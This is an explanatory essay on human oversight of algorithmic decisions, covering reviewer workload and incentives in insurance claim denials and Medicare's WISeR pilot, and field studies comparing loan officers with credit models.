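In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This helps a lender whose staff refuse to use an accurate score. It is a concern for human review, though, because being able to make small adjustments might make a reviewer comfortable with a recommendation she has not examined.

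People may also accept advice that suits what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues report that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own, but their evidence is mixed. Professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one, and the full report is inconsistent about whether the generic AI's bias against Italians had more effect on Italian or German professionals.

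Extra information affects whether a reviewer's disagreement is useful, rather than whether it happens. Lee and colleagues describe a study of child welfare hotlines in which workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the system displayed it incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers handled the calls themselves, so they could notice when a score did not fit. Even a sceptical reviewer cannot notice this if she sees only billing codes.

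### From experiments to paid reviewers

Green and Chen's participants were members of the public who predicted outcomes for a few dollars, with no training in credit and no customers to answer to. Green and Chen accept that their results do not show how experts make real decisions, but they cite research in which financial professionals were at least as prone as other people to some of the same biases. Professional experience did not stop an earlier cue about risk from influencing them.

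Field experiments with professionals have generally found that scores change decisions less than one might fear. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective US university that gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models gave different scores to 73% of the applicants, so chance often decided whether an officer saw the higher or the lower score.

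When admissions officers saw the higher score, an applicant's chance of admission rose by 0.42 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error runs from roughly −0.2 to +1.1 points, so the data can't rule out an increase of about a quarter in an applicant's chances. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. They had the material and the authority to reach their own view, which many claims reviewers lack.

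Evidence from courts is similar. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial that gave a judge risk scores and a recommendation for randomly selected defendants. According to Lee and colleagues, the information had little overall effect on decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

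None of this shows that professionals catch errors. An officer who ignores a score is neither misled nor helped by it. The admissions study did not assess which decisions were correct, because admissions have no agreed right answer.

These experiments differ most from an insurer's claims department in volume. The Joint Research Centre's professionals made 12 choices each and Green and Chen's participants made 40 predictions each, while one Cigna medical director signed about 60,000 denials in a month. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a person who reviews 12 files has an 11% chance of seeing at least one error, and a person who reviews 40 has a 33% chance. A short experiment therefore has to make errors common to study them, but complacency and the rare-target effect should be strongest when errors are rare.

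*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for trials that measure how a person's response to an algorithm changes over many decisions. Its list of what to record about existing trials includes how many decisions each person made and whether the researchers took explicit steps to measure such changes. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic.

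Seeing recommendations repeatedly does not necessarily make people defer to them. Green and Chen cite studies in which judges in Kentucky and Virginia relied less on risk scores over time. But judges hear from the defendant's lawyer and explain their decisions in public, while a reviewer working through a queue of low-value claims does neither.

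## How workload, pay and targets shape review

A reviewer who trusts a model as much as it deserves can still approve nearly everything it recommends. Her employer decides how many files she gets, what she must write when she disagrees and what earns her a bonus, and those decisions can make her review a formality.

### Hours needed and hours available

If an insurer wanted a doctor to spend ten minutes on each of 300,000 proposed denials, instead of the 1.2 seconds alleged at Cigna, the reviews would take 50,000 hours. To finish in two months, the insurer would need about 150 doctors working full time on these reviews.

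If the insurer employs ten doctors for this work, together they have 3,400 hours, or 41 seconds per claim. Better training might help them use the 41 seconds well, but they can't read long medical records in that time. They could instead read 20,400 files for ten minutes each and sign the other 93% unread. That would probably catch more errors, especially if they chose the files about which the software was least certain, but most claims would get no review.

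Software makes a shortage of review time more likely. When a nurse had to prepare each denial by hand, staffing limited the number of proposed denials. A program can propose another 100,000 overnight, but the hours available for review stay the same unless someone hires more doctors.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether hiring them makes sense depends on what their review achieves. Let *e*, *d* and *f* again be the error, detection and false override rates. Let *L* be the loss avoided by correcting one error, *M* the loss from one false override and *c* the cost of reviewing one file. The review is worth its cost if

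*e*·*d*·*L* − (1 − *e*)·*f*·*M* > *c*

Suppose 5% of a model's denials are wrong, and a doctor who reviews them catches 40% of the wrong ones but mistakenly reverses 1% of the correct ones. Each review takes ten minutes of her time, which costs $25. If the claim is for a $350 blood test and each kind of mistake costs $350, her review is worth an average of $3.68 per file. Spending $25 on it would be wasteful even for someone who cared about the patient's money as much as the insurer's. It might be better to pay such claims automatically, as Cigna once did with its nerve test.

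For a $20,000 nursing stay, the same calculation gives $210, and the review is clearly worth having. But this assumes that whoever pays for the review also bears the loss from a wrong denial, and an insurer mostly doesn't. When its doctor corrects a wrong denial, the insurer must pay the $20,000. If she lets the denial through, the insurer pays only if the patient appeals and wins. If the chance of that is 10%, correcting the error costs the insurer $18,000 on average, so its *L* is negative.

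| Whose losses count | *L* | *M* | Value of the review per file, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral regulator's, who counts either mistake as $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $210 |
| The patient's | $20,000 | 0 | $400 |
| The insurer's | −$18,000 | $20,000 | −$550 |

On these figures, the insurer would lose money by having a careful reviewer even if she worked for nothing. The calculation leaves out fines, lawsuits, lost customers, and the hospital bill if a patient goes home too early and falls ill again. Those costs would have to average $28,750 for each uncorrected wrong denial before the insurer recovered the $25.

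Few patients appeal a denied claim, so the chance that a denial will be overturned is usually low. But patients of five large insurers won about half of their appeals in 2025, according to a Bloomberg analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026).

A bank has a stronger financial reason to check approvals than refusals. For the card issuer in the earlier example, catching a bad approval saves $900, while catching a bad refusal earns $100. A family wrongly refused a mortgage may lose a house, but that loss does not appear in the bank's accounts.

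### Agreement is quicker than disagreement

Few reviewers work out the value of their own review. They respond to paperwork and targets, which often make agreement the easier choice.

A company makes disagreeing with the model more work if it requires written reasons only for overrides. Suppose a reviewer must finish 400 files in an eight-hour day. Reading takes one minute per file, which leaves her 80 minutes. If each override takes five minutes to write up, she has time for 16, or 4% of her files. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, 40 of the files contain errors, and she must let at least 24 through even if she recognises every one.

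Asking reviewers to explain why they disagree with an automated decision discourages favouritism and gives an auditor something to check. However, a company could get the same protection with less bias towards agreeing by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed.

Speed is also much easier to measure than accuracy. The software already records how many files each person has closed, but somebody has to review the files again to find out how many were decided correctly. Cigna's scorecards counted cases, and the 1% target alleged at naviHealth went further by treating disagreement with the algorithm as poor performance.

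### Loan officers on a volume bonus

The clearest evidence that pay changes judgment comes from a pilot that one of the largest US commercial banks ran in New England in 2005. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied it in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*. The bank had previously paid its small business loan officers a fixed salary. In the pilot, about half of them received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus, while the others stayed on a fixed salary. The amount an officer lent counted for half of the bonus formula, and the number of loans and the speed of decisions counted for a quarter each.

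The bank hoped the bonus would encourage officers to find new customers. Officers who were offered it made 31% more loans, and their average loan was 15% larger. According to the paper's abstract, they attracted new applications, but its tests found no significant increase. The officers mostly approved more of the people who would have applied anyway. About 17% of the loans they approved were for more than the applicant had requested, compared with about 3.5% for officers on a salary.

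Within a year, 5.2% of the loans approved by officers on the bonus had fallen at least 90 days overdue, compared with 4.2% for the other officers. Both groups approved applicants with similar credit scores, so Agarwal and Ben-David infer that the officers on the bonus were ignoring unfavourable soft information, such as doubts that came up in an interview. These officers gave external credit scores nearly twice as much weight as before, and their own risk ratings much less. The change in pay caused this shift, though an observer might have attributed it to automation bias.

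The inference about soft information is indirect, because nobody recorded what the officers knew and chose to ignore. Larger loans also explain part of the rise in defaults. The bank assigned officers according to which of two personnel computer systems held their records, not at random, but the two groups had looked alike in 2004, and the analysis compares the same officers before and after the change.

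The bank had two safeguards. Officers lost the bonus if a later check found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. The committee that made the credit decisions also included a branch manager whose pay depended on how the loans performed. Neither safeguard prevented the rise in defaults. The bank's risk managers, who monitored the pilot monthly, noticed the increase and recommended ending the bonus in early 2006.

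These officers sold loans as well as judging them, so the result may not fully apply to people who only review. Agarwal and Ben-David cite an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) that examined the approval decision more directly. When the researchers rewarded Indian loan officers for volume, the officers approved more applications and loan quality fell.

### Officers who could not override the rating

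A bank that distrusts its loan officers' judgment might take the decision away from them. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 consumer loan applications from 2008 to 2010 at a major European bank that had already done this. A program rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24, using only recorded data such as income, debts and past accounts. It rejected everyone rated worse than a cut-off, and the loan officer could not override the rejection.

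Loan officers at one bank could change the data behind a rating and ask for a new one. They did so often, requesting 442,255 ratings in all. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. They were most likely to try again when the first rating just missed the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009 but left the officers' targets unchanged, the jump in repeat attempts moved to the new cut-off.

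In one case, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the program rated the customer 12, one step too low to pass. She raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing rating of 11. She then corrected the debts to €19,000. When the application failed again, she changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

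Some repeat attempts must have been honest corrections, but the default rates suggest that others were not. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a default rate 10–15% higher, and defaults were also more common when officers had made their attempts quickly. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that officers with weak sales manipulated ratings more towards the end of the year, and estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

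This bank's override rate was zero by design. Its official records kept only the last attempt for each application, so an auditor who relied on them would have found that every loan matched its rating. The researchers could see the earlier attempts only because a little-used risk management system had stored them.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

A current US programme ties review companies' pay to how much care they deny. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in January 2026. Under the model, traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington asks for prior authorization for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. One technology company in each state handles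 the requests with the help of AI. Doctors may skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), which the agency updated in May 2026, sets out what a company earns for each denied request that stands:

payment = 25% × benchmark × (1 − discount) × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area. The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare's existing contractors denied on medical grounds in 2025. If the benchmark is $2,000 and the discount is 10%, a company with a good quality score earns $450 for a denial and nothing for an approval.

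The WISeR formula is an unusual way to pay reviewers. CMS pays its ordinary contractors based on what their claims reviews cost (Senate material reproduced on congress.wiki, 2026). *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a law firm's summary, describes the WISeR formula as a departure from prior authorization laws, which generally restrict payment based on coverage decisions.

#### The clinician and the other safeguards

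CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every proposed denial and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria. Approvals do not need this review, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists automatic approval wherever possible as an aim. The company handling the request normally has three days to decide. The participant guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review and does not cover how the company should pay or assess the clinician.

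CMS argues that the payment rules discourage wrong denials. A doctor can resubmit a request as often as she likes, and the company pays for each review but gets paid at most once. It loses that payment if she succeeds within 120 days or if someone later wins an appeal. These rules raise the company's *L* in the inequality because a wrong denial is more likely to cost it money, but they do little to discourage wrong denials that nobody contests.

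CMS also audits decisions and includes accuracy in the quality score, but the score has a small effect on pay. A company with 85% or more of the available points receives the full payment, and one with less than 60% still receives 90%. The lower-scoring company could make up the difference by issuing about 11% more denials it is paid for. CMS can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

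The best argument for paying review companies this way is that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards unnecessary care. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* cites a government watchdog's finding that Medicare spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years. A reviewer who earns the same whatever she finds has no financial reason to look for waste. But giving the review company the opposite incentive to the doctor's does not ensure that the right patients get care, because the company could cut spending by the intended amount while denying the wrong requests.

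#### First results

The first published study, a research letter by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA*, compared the six states with the rest of the country. Epidural injections fell by 15.0% in the first six months and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports that services CMS had planned to include but left out showed no real drop, which suggests that the programme caused the declines.

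Neprash said that the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second, as might happen if delays, rather than medical judgments, kept some patients from treatment at first. Doctors may also have stopped proposing injections they expected the company to refuse, in which case no clinician would have reviewed them.

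The approval figures are hard to interpret. The head of Humata Health, the company that covers Oklahoma, told reporters that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. That figure excludes requests the system did not consider supported, which a clinician has to check. In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the programme. The other 38% might include many incomplete requests as well as requests judged not medically necessary.

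A case from Oklahoma suggests that a clinician's review can miss a plain contradiction. James Webb, a radiologist, told reporters that Humata denied a request because of numbness, even though he had documented four times that the patient had none. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations. If Webb's account is right, the clinician either did not compare the stated reason with the record or made the mistake herself.

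CMS has intervened mainly over service problems. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS ordered Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington, to submit a corrective plan because it had missed decision deadlines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records on the programme. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, those records show that CMS asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans within three months. The requests concerned delays, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. A company under pressure to meet deadlines can hire more clinicians or give each one less time per denial.

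## Whether loan officers improve on algorithmic credit decisions

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and no bonus at stake may make worse decisions than the model she oversees. Lending is a good area in which to test this because borrowers eventually repay or default. In two large comparisons, models did better than loan officers who worked without them. Officers who could adjust a model's recommendation sometimes improved on it, mainly when they learned something that was not in the model's data.

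### Outcomes that nobody observes

A loan officer's refusals are hard to score because the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. For example, if a model recommends approving 100 people for a credit card and an officer declines 20 of them, the bank can't tell how many of those 20 would have defaulted.

The bank's records don't show how many of the 20 applicants the officer refused would have defaulted. In the earlier card issuer example, a customer who repays brings in $100 and one who defaults costs $900. At those figures, her refusals cost the bank $1,000 if one of the 20 would have defaulted, and saved it $3,000 if five would have.

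A loan officer's approvals are easier to check than her refusals, because the bank gets a repayment record for everyone she approves against the model's advice. It gets no such record for applicants she refuses, so her mistakes leave evidence only when she is too generous.

Random assignment avoids much of this problem. If a lender randomly assigns each application to an officer or a model, the two groups of applicants should be about equally creditworthy. Researchers can then compare what the lender earned from each group without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. They can also keep all the officers in place and randomly choose which ones get a new tool.

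Default rates alone can still mislead, because a stricter decision-maker lends to safer borrowers. Suppose a model approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 5% default, and an officer approves 300 of a similar 1,000, of whom 3% default. On the card issuer's figures, the model's loans earn $25,000 and the officer's earn $21,000, even though the officer's loans default at a lower rate.

### Car loans with and without an underwriter

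In 2013, a large US car lender began sending each application at random either to a human underwriter or to a program that made the whole decision. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans. The experiment covered about 2 million applications and produced some 140,000 loans, according to slides Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021.

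Those percentages are relative. The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% on the money invested, and the program's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The program's default rate was 1.6 points lower, in a market where nearly a quarter of borrowers defaulted. The program also charged about 0.44 points more interest.

The researchers did not see what happened to applicants the lender refused. However, the program and the underwriters produced roughly the same number of loans, so the program did not achieve its lower default rate by lending to far fewer people. Some loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate the profit on those. Among loans that had reached the end of their term, the program's lead was 2.5 points, so the estimates can't explain the result.

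The underwriters' incentives probably explain part of the gap. Car dealers offer each loan to several lenders, which bid for it, and an underwriter who wants to win can offer a low interest rate. The lender had tried to limit this by restricting high-risk borrowers' loans when they exceeded 125% of the car's value. The underwriters' loans bunched just below that threshold. Loan officers at the European bank behaved similarly when they tried again after a rating just missed the cut-off.

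Jansen and colleagues found that the program did especially well on loans just below the limit. Its default rate on these loans was 8 points lower than the underwriters' after three years, and its profit was 7.5 points higher. The underwriters had followed the lender's rule but still taken on the risks it was meant to prevent.

The program's advantage also grew with the complexity of the loan, which Jansen and colleagues measured by the expected error in predicting whether the borrower would default. Lenders often argue, by contrast, that difficult applications should go to a person, who can weigh unusual circumstances. The program's profit lead was 4.1 points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* reports similar results for people and the program on simple, low-risk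 loans.

This experiment tested replacing underwriters with a program rather than having them review its recommendations. Underwriters who saw a recommendation might have priced risky loans better, or they might have undercut it to win the bid. The underwriters' incentives also conflicted with the lender's, so a better pay scheme could have narrowed the gap between them and the program.

Khoei reports in *When Models Fail* that car lenders differ widely in how much they automate, and that some still rely mainly on people.

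### What officers do with recorded data

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) shows in more detail where loan officers fall short, using records from a Chinese small business lender that had no scoring algorithm at the time. Between 2011 and 2015, the lender randomly assigned applications to officers at its headquarters. The officers saw 70 recorded facts about each borrower and photographs of the business, and could phone the borrower, relatives or coworkers. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, so an officer mainly decided whether to lend and how much.

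Liu trained a model on part of the data to predict repayment. He then used the rest to test a rule that gave larger loans to the borrowers predicted to repay. He estimated that the rule would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

That figure comes from a simulation, since no borrower received a loan on the model's terms. A larger loan can itself make default more likely, so Liu had to estimate and allow for that effect. His result is therefore less direct than the one from the car loan experiment. It also concerns loan sizes and does not show how refused applicants would have behaved.

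Liu then trained a separate model to imitate each officer. The 70 facts become 205 variables if each category, such as each industry, counts separately. The officers' decisions depended on between 25 and 56 of these variables, while 147 were useful in the model that predicted repayment. The officers also mostly added up the facts one by one, so they could easily miss a combination, for example if education mattered more for repayment in some industries than in others.

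The loan officers reacted too strongly to alarming numbers in borrowers' accounts, giving these borrowers smaller loans than the model's predictions justified. Liu defined a borrower's accounts as alarming if at least one figure was among the worst 5% for all borrowers. This was true of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not, so an alarming figure only modestly raises the estimated risk of default. If 10% of all borrowers defaulted, about 16.5% of those with an alarming figure would default.

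#### Where the officers knew more

The same officers had an advantage in soft information. Liu measured it as the part of an officer's decision that the imitation model could not explain from the recorded facts. If an officer lent more than her usual pattern predicted, she had presumably seen or heard something encouraging. This unexplained part strongly predicted how the loan turned out.

The measure is indirect and would also include any skilful use of recorded facts by an officer that the imitation model failed to learn. But the unexplained part predicted repayment, which it should not have done if it were only mood or carelessness.

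Officers gathered more soft information after seeing an alarming figure, presumably because a sudden fall in cash flow, for example, gave them something specific to ask about. The abstract of a later version of *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* calls such figures "red flags" that guide an officer's limited attention. A lender might therefore do well to use the model to assess how bad the fall is and have the officer find out why it happened.

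Liu also tried to capture some of the officers' knowledge in a model. He trained it only on loans handled by the officers who were best at gathering soft information, so that it gave more weight to recorded facts that correlate with what those officers had learned. In his tests, this model made better decisions than either the officers or the original model.

### A slider for trade creditors

Suppliers often let business customers pay weeks after delivery, which makes the supplier a lender. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 such lenders that used Credit2B, a credit information platform. The platform's model gave every customer a credit score and a recommended credit limit. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to adjust the limit based on their expertise and private information.

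The other lenders could still depart from the recommendation when they extended credit, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Lenders who received the slider then increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total, and their increases were on average much larger than their cuts.

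Costello and colleagues then compared the two groups' whole portfolios, so they didn't have to guess how any one customer would have behaved with a different limit. Customers of the lenders with the slider went on to pay more reliably and had better credit scores.

All of the improvement in credit risk came from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for public companies or for private firms on social media, apparently because the model had enough data on them to match what a supplier knew. This is evidence against the common view that small private firms always benefit from a lender who knows them personally.

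When lenders were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more sales orders. This may have been a sensible trade for a supplier with a good profit margin, but a model that predicts only late payment could not weigh the extra sales against the risk. The experiment was too short to show whether the sales made up for the risk in the long run.

These results may not apply to bank lending, because trade credit is short-term and usually carries no explicit interest, and a supplier that ships goods every month learns things about its customer that a bank does not. Another reason for caution is that Costello served on the platform's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

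### Explanations and selective overrides

The slider let lenders act on what they knew but did not help them find the model's mistakes. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microloan company to test whether giving human evaluators more information, or an explanation of the machine's recommendation, would help. The smaller set of information had 12 common items, such as income and payment history. The larger set added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and visits to places such as cinemas and hospitals.

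W. P. Carey News' *Better together* gives these default rates for the company:

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company, before it used AI | 12.8% |
| People, with the larger data set | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with the larger data set | 5.2% |
| People and AI, with the larger data set and explanations | 3.1% |

The abstract of *1 + 1 > 2?* reports that people improved on the machine's decisions only when they had both extensive information and explanations. An explanation probably helps little if someone cannot compare it with the facts of the case, and 72 facts are hard to use without some guide to which ones mattered.

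The evaluators also reduced a gender bias. The AI relied heavily on online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, and men are more likely to play. Evaluators can question whether gaming has much to do with repaying a loan only if they see an explanation that mentions it, rather than just "approve" or "decline".

The fall from 5.2% to 3.1% is large, but W. P. Carey News does not give the number of loans approved. If the evaluators mainly rejected the riskiest of the applicants the AI would have accepted, the company could have achieved a similar fall by tightening the AI's cut-off.

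A related experiment by Wang and colleagues bears on that doubt. It also varied the amount of information and whether evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons, and found that people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Lu told ASU News that the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. A stricter cut-off could not have reduced wrongful rejections. However, the two experiments share two authors and a very similar design, so they provide less evidence than two independent studies would.

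Algorithm self-contradiction, as Wang and colleagues call it, led evaluators to disagree at the right time. A model might, for example, recommend refusing an applicant and list his steady income and low debts among its main reasons. An evaluator can notice that this recommendation needs checking without being a better forecaster than the model. General differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not improve the results.

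More disagreement was not always better. Lu said that the gains came from correcting a small number of cases and that excessive disagreement made decisions worse. This is what one would expect if an evaluator overrides the model first where her doubts are strongest. Suppose the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases:

| Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
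| 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 90 |

These numbers are invented. With 100 overrides, the evaluator corrects twice as many errors as with 20, but the total number of errors nearly doubles because the model was right in most of the cases she doubted only slightly. A manager who saw the good results of the first 20 overrides and told her to be more sceptical of the model would cause more errors.

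How confident a loan officer should be before overruling a model's rejection depends on how much the lender loses by approving someone who defaults and by refusing someone who would have repaid. On the card issuer's figures, the officer should approve an applicant the model would reject only if she is at least 90% sure that he will repay. A vague impression that the applicant is honest would rarely justify that much confidence.

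### A lender that brought its officers back

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a lending company in Zhejiang, China. It relied on loan officers until 2020 and then let an AI decide every application. In mid-2023, it brought people back to make the final decision. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and growing competition pushed it towards small businesses that were harder to assess from data.

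*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies 18,490 loans that 24 officers at one company approved in 2024. An AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, makes the decision and writes down the reasons. Few reviewers of automated decisions get this much time or such direct access to the customer.

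They used their authority freely. The AI had advised denial on 61% of the loans in the study. This isn't the share of denials that officers overrode, because the company may not keep data on applicants it refuses, and so nobody can count the denials that officers upheld. They also changed the terms:

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (Chinese yuan, CNY) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
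| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term in months | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (CNY) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

On average, the officers' decisions earned CNY 1,044 more per loan, or 8.6%. But Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans, sometimes by a large amount.

The profit figures do not deduct the officers' pay. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024, so at CNY 1,044 each she would have added about CNY 827,000 in profit. If the estimate of the AI's profit is right, this probably comfortably covers her salary, which also pays for the time she spent on applicants she refused.

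#### How much of the gain comes from lending more

Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the company would have earned on the AI's terms. In their worked example, the AI recommends a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8%, the officer grants CNY 200,000 at 13.8%, and the customer borrows CNY 100,000. The researchers assume that the customer would have borrowed half as much if the limit had been half as large. The actual profit is CNY 5,933, and the estimated profit on the AI's terms is CNY 3,491.

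The officer's decision earned more in this example only because the company lent twice as much. The return on the amount lent was 5.9% on her terms and 7.0% on the AI's. If the company could have lent the other CNY 50,000 to a similar customer at the AI's rate, it would have earned more by following the AI.

On average, officers granted 27% more credit than the AI recommended, for 8.6% more profit. The extra CNY 34,899 of credit per loan earned CNY 1,044, a return of about 3%, compared with 9.5% on the credit the AI recommended. These rates are rough because customers don't always borrow up to their limit. A company with money to spare would still benefit from the extra lending, but one with limited funds might have better uses for them.

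The assumption about borrowing therefore matters. Chen and colleagues support it by showing that customers borrowed about 0.90 yuan more for each extra yuan of credit limit. But officers may have granted higher limits to customers who wanted to borrow more, in which case the limit did not cause all of the extra borrowing.

The estimate also depends on what the company would have done with the money if it had followed the AI's advice to deny a loan. It assumes that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, and that the new borrower would have repaid just as the original one did. The estimate thus does not really test whether the officers were right to approve these borrowers. Assuming no replacement loan would set the AI's profit on these cases to zero and make the officers' contribution much larger, while assuming a safer borrower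 might make the AI's decisions more profitable than the officers'.

#### Would default have been the same?

The estimate also assumes that a borrower would have been equally likely to default on either set of terms. This seems implausible, because a smaller loan is generally easier to repay, and a higher rate or a shorter term makes repayment harder.

The bias could go in either direction. If the average terms in the table applied to ordinary loans with equal monthly payments, the borrower would pay about CNY 8,700 a month on the AI's terms and about CNY 7,600 on the officer's, even though the officer's loan is larger. But the company sets a separate repayment schedule each time a customer draws on the credit, so the real difference may be smaller or reversed.

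A small drop in serious defaults under the AI's terms would erase the officers' lead. The company would have saved about CNY 1,044 per loan if those terms had prevented the total loss of an average AI-sized loan in 0.8% of cases. At the US car lender, the default rate differed by twice that percentage depending on whether a person or a program decided.

The Chinese company, however, had few such losses to prevent. About 16% of its loans were at least 10 days late at some point, which it counts as default, but it nearly always recovered the principal, so the assumption about default is less damaging here than it would be at most lenders. The company's recovery methods can include contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying, and profit figures don't include the harm this does to borrowers.

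Chen and colleagues repeated their main analysis without the loans that the company counted as in default and got broadly similar results. That analysis covers when officers contribute more or less, not whether they contribute on average. The study's evidence on when they contribute is stronger, because an error that affected all the estimates equally would not change the comparison between kinds of loan.

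#### When officers helped and when they hurt

The next table shows how much an officer's estimated contribution changed under various conditions, per CNY 100,000 borrowed. The average contribution was about CNY 209 on the same scale.

| Condition | Share of loans | Change in contribution (CNY) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +460 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
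| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +219 |
| Officer noted the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +215 |
| Officer approved the loan in a peak hour | 25.6% | −233 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −481 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than usual that day | 41.1% | −700 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −998 |
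| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,465 |

Most of the positive items are facts that an officer could learn only by talking to someone. One officer noted that a borrower had taken on more debt to renovate his home and that the work was finished. A model's data can include the debt, but probably not the fact that the spending has ended.

Officers tended to do worse when they reviewed business licences and bank statements that the AI had already processed. Chen and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, and one officer told them that people with more than ten years of experience had better judgment than the model. Liu's officers had the same weakness with recorded data. Officers may also request documents more often when they have learned nothing new from the meeting and are looking for another basis for their decision.

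Loan officers contributed less when they shared a home province with the applicant, which suggests that favouritism outweighed any benefit from knowing the area. Pressure to keep up with colleagues also lowered their contribution, and the company encouraged this pressure by displaying everyone's approvals on a large screen in the meeting room.

The biggest loss, on borrowers with other debts, is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues argue that the AI handles these complicated cases better and that officers fail to defer to it. Their measure compares two decisions about the same loan, but this doesn't completely remove the effect of the borrower's risk, as they say it does. If an officer doubles the AI's loan amount, she doubles the profit on a good borrower and the loss on a bad one, so the same decision looks worse when the borrower is riskier.

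Together, the conditions explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution, so a manager could not use them to predict whether an officer had improved a particular loan.

#### When the company began to reward quality

Until July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, and the number of loans they approved seems to have mattered most. The company then began weighing that number equally with the default rate on loans each officer had approved in the previous 12 months.

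Soft information became more valuable during the year. A note about family support was associated with an extra CNY 204 per CNY 100,000 borrowed in the first half and CNY 787 in the second. The loss on borrowers from the officer's home province shrank from CNY 1,569 to CNY 306, which suggests that officers did fewer favours once a default could affect their evaluation.
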